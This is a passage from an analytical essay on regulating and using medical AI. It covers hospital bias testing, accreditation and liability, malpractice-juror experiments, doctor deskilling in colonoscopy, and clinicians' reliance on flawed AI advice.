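Price proposes that hospitals, professional organizations or insurers check what the FDA does not. Estimates of how many hospitals already check for bias differ. The federal health technology office, ONC, reports that 73% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2023 had tested it for bias on their own data, rising to 74% in 2024. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that Paige Nong and colleagues, who used the same 2023 survey, found that only 44% had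 done so.

The figures differ because ONC's 73% includes every hospital that had tested any of its models for bias, even just one. Nong's 44% matches ONC's figure for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. That share rose to 57% in 2024, although the share that had tested any model barely changed. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the survey did not check how good their tests were.

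Nearly all the improvement came from hospitals that belong to a larger system. The table shows what share of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models.

| Type of evaluation | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2023 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| Monitoring after adoption | Not asked | 38% | Not asked | 62% |

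The gap in testing for bias almost doubled in a year, from 16 percentage points to 31. Independent hospitals also use predictive AI much less, at 37% compared with 86%, so fewer of their patients are exposed to untested models or benefit from good ones.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them, probably because building and testing take the same skills. The in-house systems that worry Price may therefore get more scrutiny than he expected. A small hospital that uses a model from its health-record supplier could be a bigger problem, especially if the FDA has not reviewed that model either.

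Money and skills would help small hospitals, but they would still have too few patients to detect a rise in injuries on their own. In the invented example, a hospital with 1,000 patients a year would see two injuries instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Small hospitals need to pool their results, and someone outside the hospitals should do the pooling.

### Professional bodies and insurers

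Professional bodies have begun to do some of this. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. Its earlier guidance, published with an industry group called the Coalition for Health AI, recommends local testing, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety problems. Hospitals seek the commission's ordinary accreditation partly because it helps them qualify for payment by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. They have less reason to seek the voluntary AI certification, and those with the weakest testing are probably the least likely to apply.

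The American College of Radiology, which Price named in 2019 as a body that could help, launched an AI accreditation program in December 2026. The program is too new to have results, but since 2024 the college has recognized imaging centers that keep a list of their AI tools and monitor them. It also runs a registry that collects performance data from many sites, which could reveal a fault that injures only one more patient at each hospital. Radiology is an easier place to start than most fields because specialists can often check the AI's answers, as they can with eye images.

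Insurers have been less prominent. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring generative AI devices after sale, while payers, a term that includes insurers, "may have a role to play". Insurers could have considerable influence. Medicare already requires outpatient imaging centers to be accredited before it will pay them for advanced scans such as MRI. An insurer could similarly refuse to pay for the use of an AI tool until the hospital had tested it, though applying such a rule to all hospitals alike would hurt small ones most.

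### Who pays for an injury

Certification and testing would matter more to hospitals if they had to pay for the injuries that testing could prevent. The Brookings report leaves out hospital liability, but Price and I. Glenn Cohen address it in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024). They propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that happen within their systems, including those involving AI. A hospital can adapt software to its own patients and monitor its performance, which an individual doctor usually cannot. But it needs information from the developer to do this, so liability would shift to a developer that keeps that information secret.

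This gives the report's remedy the incentive it lacked. Nong's team suggests that some hospitals skip testing because it is expensive, brings no financial reward or does not seem to be required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Liability would change how hospitals weigh all three reasons. It would apply to both in-house and commercial systems, regardless of which ones the FDA chose to regulate, and would give developers a reason to share what they know. Insurers might also get involved, because a company that covers a hospital's legal costs would want to know how the hospital tests its software.

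The proposal is much harder to defend for a small independent hospital. Suppose a developer gives a 25-bed rural hospital every document it asks for. The developer has withheld nothing, so the hospital remains liable, but it has no one who can interpret the documents and too few patients to detect a fault. It might stop using AI that would have helped its patients, or buy more insurance and keep using the AI without testing it. Price and Cohen's rule would work better if developers also had to help such hospitals test the AI, or pay for a registry that does it for them, before liability could pass to the hospital.

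## Doctors' changing work and training

Most hospitals still rely on a doctor to notice when software is wrong about a particular patient, however well they test it. Price worries that doctors may get worse at this. He reports some scholars' concern that doctors will lose knowledge and skill over time, until they can no longer catch AI's errors or add to medical knowledge. He also expects specialties such as radiology to change a great deal as software takes over much of their work.

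For the second worry Price cites two law professors and a computer scientist, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes demonstrably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis.
2. Malpractice law then requires its use, because a hospital or doctor who does without it falls below the expected standard of care.
3. Hospitals need fewer doctors to make those diagnoses, so fewer people learn how.
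4. Medical records fill up with the AI's own diagnoses, and nobody has the data or the skill to see where it is wrong.

Suppose two diseases cause the same symptoms, and the AI always diagnoses the more common one. Every patient gets the drug for that disease, and 70% recover. A doctor who disagreed with the AI might have tried the other drug on some of the remaining 30%, and the records would show whether it worked. Without such doctors, the records include no patients who took the other drug, so the next AI system trained on them will make the same mistake. Froomkin and colleagues call this a "diagnostic monoculture" and add that it could arise without any lawsuits if AI were cheap enough.

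AI already beats doctors on some tests. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomized trial in which 50 doctors worked through six written cases, some with help from OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do better. Written cases are easier to diagnose than real patients, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. Even so, the result resembles the future that Froomkin and colleagues describe, in which involving a doctor makes the diagnosis worse.

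### The legal risk of overriding AI

Courts have decided few cases on AI and malpractice, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 people considered two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

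In the brain bleed case, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the researchers did not mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. The figure rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, and it was 78.7% in the cancer case. Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist if they knew how often the AI made mistakes. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors knew how often its all-clear was wrong.

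The radiologist was wrong in both stories, as is usual when a patient has grounds to sue. Correctly ignoring a false alarm injures no one, so the radiologist gets no credit for it from a jury. If the radiologist acts on the false alarm instead, the patient usually just has another scan. A cautious radiologist therefore has a reason to follow almost every alarm. Bernstein fears that this will lead to unnecessary tests, but Sánchez found no study that had checked whether it does.

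Reviewing a scan a second time may give radiologists some protection from blame. In a follow-up experiment, 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had reviewed it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The second review also takes some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

Price himself had suggested a different danger, that the law would discourage doctors from following AI when it recommends something unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Each read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. The Americans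 rated the doctor's decision from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable):

| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Doctors who gave the unusual dose got a better rating if the AI had recommended it (5.16) than if they had overruled the AI to give it (4.74). There was no clear penalty for rejecting unusual advice, and the German doctors' ratings also showed a penalty only for rejecting standard advice. Price's fear therefore looks exaggerated, as does the idea that doctors must always follow the AI's advice.

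None of these experiments confirms Froomkin and colleagues' prediction that courts will punish a hospital for having no AI. In the brain bleed case, the radiologist without AI fared only slightly worse than the one whose AI agreed. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a duty to use or rely on AI should arise only where an institution has endorsed the system and doctors have enough information to judge its advice. The evidence so far suggests that the legal pressure begins when a doctor disagrees with AI the hospital has already installed.

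In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a shield could increase the pressure on doctors to follow AI advice if it protected those who follow bad advice but not those who reject good advice, because following the AI would always be legally safer.

### Fewer radiologists?

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon do better. But demand for American radiologists is growing, and their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026), the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which the radiologists' professional body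 founded, also points to rising workloads and more use of imaging.

Froomkin and colleagues expected that if hospitals replaced radiologists with AI, pay would fall and medical students would then avoid the specialty. This has not happened, but the prediction has not really been tested, because hospitals have mostly given radiologists AI to work with instead of replacing them. Growing demand for scans may not protect jobs forever. If AI cut the work of reading each scan by 44%, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial, the number of scans would have to rise by 79% to keep the same number of radiologists equally busy. AI would save less work on mammograms in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each image.

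### Do doctors lose their skills?

Doctors who keep their jobs can still lose skills that software has taken over, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

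In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

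The loss would be alarming in so short a time, but AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed appointments to see more people from their waiting lists. The study counted 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two groups could have differed in other ways, and the doctors may have been more rushed in the later period.

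Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors working without AI in those trials had already become less attentive from using it. A simpler explanation for the lower rate is that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

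| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors clearly did better while using AI. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, although the trial could have missed a small decline and did not count the smallest polyps. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had become less watchful but had not forgotten how to find an adenoma, though patients would still be at risk on a day when the AI broke down.

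Froomkin and colleagues are more concerned about people who never acquire the skill, but neither study covers such people. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Testing this concern would require following doctors who trained with AI from their first day and then had to work without it.

No one has shown that records full of AI diagnoses contain undetected errors. Epic's sepsis model is a poor example because the doctors who used it still had their skills but could not judge its accuracy one patient at a time.

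### More time for patients

Price also describes a hopeful future in which AI frees doctors to spend more time with patients. Trials of note-taking software test this most directly, and two randomized trials in *NEJM AI* in 2025 found modest benefits. Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two such products or to neither. One product, Nabla, reduced the time doctors spent on each note by about 9.5% compared with using neither, while Microsoft's product made no clear difference. In the other trial, Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin studied 66 clinicians and found that the software saved them about half an hour a day and reduced burnout.

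A doctor who sees 20 patients a day could use a spare half hour to give each of them another 90 seconds or to see one or two more patients. Doctors may choose the extra patients, as Price warned, although they say they want more time with the ones they have. An American clinic that is paid for each visit has a financial reason to prefer extra appointments. That would disappoint patients hoping for a longer conversation, but it could be the better use of the time in a town where people wait weeks to see a doctor.

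### Can training help doctors reject bad advice?

Price also gives a gloomier forecast, in which doctors face a "monsoon of uninterpretable predictions and recommendations from competing algorithms". In either case, he wants medical schools to teach doctors to evaluate and interpret AI. Some have started, including Harvard Medical School, which in 2024 introduced a month-long course on AI's uses and limitations for new students in one of its programs. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy also recently published a curriculum for specialists on using AI safely.

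Even skilled doctors can follow bad advice from AI. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, and no patient's health was at stake. But these radiologists had not lost their skills, so maintaining doctors' skills would not by itself prevent them from following wrong suggestions.

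Teaching doctors about AI may not solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Some received a language model's advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

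Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations more directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its advice, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

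If training and explanations help this little, requiring a doctor to approve each decision is a weak safeguard. This weakens the case for exempting decision support software from FDA review. It is also a problem for Froomkin and colleagues, who want the law to require meaningful human participation in diagnosis, because a doctor's signature on the AI's answer would not be a real check.

Hospitals could instead ask doctors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. The doctors would keep exercising their own judgment, and the hospital would learn how often they and the AI disagree and who is right. Switching the AI off on some days, as the Polish centers did, would show whether doctors were getting worse at working without it. Both measures use up some of the time that AI saves, so hospitals may need an incentive to adopt them. Froomkin and colleagues accept that keeping people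 involved will be expensive, and they consider, among other options, a tax on medical AI to support a corps of expert radiologists.
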